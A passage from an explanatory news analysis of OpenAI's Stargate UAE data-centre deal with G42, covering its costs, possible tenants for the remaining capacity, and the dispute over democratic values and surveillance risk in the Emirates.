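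The arrangement doesn't look very dangerous at the scale of the first 200 megawatts. A bill of $1.2 billion a year would be about 2 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue, and most of that revenue must come from outside the UAE, which has only about 10 million people. OpenAI doesn't need Emirati investment to pay that bill. The full gigawatt would be harder to pay for, because it would cost $6 billion a year, or about 12 percent of revenue, and OpenAI is already losing money quickly. The deal is also ordinary project finance only if OpenAI has signed a binding promise to pay, and the partners have not published one.

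Abu Dhabi bears most of the risk if G42 pays for both the buildings and the chips, but outside lenders would share it if G42 borrowed against OpenAI's rent to build the later phases.

### The other 4 gigawatts

G42 has not announced a user for the rest of the campus. The companies that can receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license are obvious candidates, and G42 was talking to two of them, Google and Microsoft, in 2025. MGX also owns stakes in Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, as Stanciuc noted. A shareholder can encourage a company to rent space nearby, but probably couldn't force it to with a stake as small as MGX's in OpenAI.

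The Emirati government will use some of the computing itself. In April 2026 it set a goal of using AI agents in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years. But 4 gigawatts is a continuous 400 watts per resident, far more than government work is likely to need, so most of the customers would have to be abroad.

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has said that the UAE could export AI services and that the infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes found no explanation of how that number was calculated and no overseas customers named in G42's announcement. The figure describes how many people live within reach of the network, so it is a poor guide to how much computing they would buy.

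OpenAI could also take more than 1 gigawatt, but it already has large spending commitments. According to Deutscher, The Information reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers. That is about 13 times its annualized revenue. The capital cost of the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi equals about 1 percent of that total, and the cost of the full gigawatt equals about 6 percent. It isn't clear whether the $665 billion includes Abu Dhabi.

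Two other developments could change how much computing capacity OpenAI wants in Abu Dhabi. The first is an inference chip that OpenAI has developed with the American company Broadcom. OpenAI intends to use the Abu Dhabi cluster mainly for inference, so it may prefer this chip for later buildings if the chip proves much cheaper to run than Nvidia's. The second is politics in the United States. Days after the November midterm elections, OpenAI promised to change how it builds data centers in the country, according to *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake* (Combs, 2026). Local opposition at home would make Abu Dhabi more attractive, despite the war, because its government welcomes data centers and does not have to face voters over them.

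### The dispute over democratic values

OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as the first project of a program it described as "rooted in democratic values, open markets, and trusted partnerships". The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies that does not allow political parties and punishes online criticism of the state. Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist, received a ten-year prison sentence in 2018, largely for his social media posts. In 2016, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab had found an attempt to infect his phone with the spyware Pegasus.

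One concern is that AI would make surveillance cheaper, because a language model can read and sort far more messages and records than a police force can. G42's history adds to this concern. In 2019 American officials told The New York Times that ToTok, an Emirati messaging app with corporate links to G42, was a government spying tool. ToTok's founders denied this. G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser.

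The November 2026 agreements don't show OpenAI helping with surveillance, and checking food imports is very different from monitoring dissidents. But the same method could apply to visas, or to permits for journalists and charities, and the five-year agreement covers government in general. Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 reportedly forbids using Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance. The announcement of OpenAI's agreements does not mention a similar ban.

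The other concern is that the version of ChatGPT planned for the Emirati government may follow local limits on speech. Residents are due to keep the global version, and OpenAI plans to disclose legal restrictions on its answers. This is better than hiding the restrictions, but residents still don't get the restricted answers.

OpenAI's broader defense is that countries will build AI systems anyway, and that it is better for them to use American technology than Chinese. Its description of the program also ties "democratic values" to coordination with the US government. On that reading, the network is democratic because a democracy oversees it, even if the partner country isn't one. This position is coherent, but OpenAI set a harder test when it launched the program in May 2025. It said then that democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control, which depends on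 what the partner government does.

It therefore matters a great deal whether OpenAI could refuse an Emirati request. OpenAI controls the models and could withdraw them, which would hurt a government that had built its services around them. But the more computing OpenAI rents in Abu Dhabi, and the more it needs investors there, the more it would lose by refusing. In his statement on the November agreements, Altman spoke of "a shared commitment to safety, accessibility and responsible innovation" and did not mention democracy. One sentence in a press release is weak evidence of a change in policy, but the Emirati government can more easily share that commitment than one to democracy.
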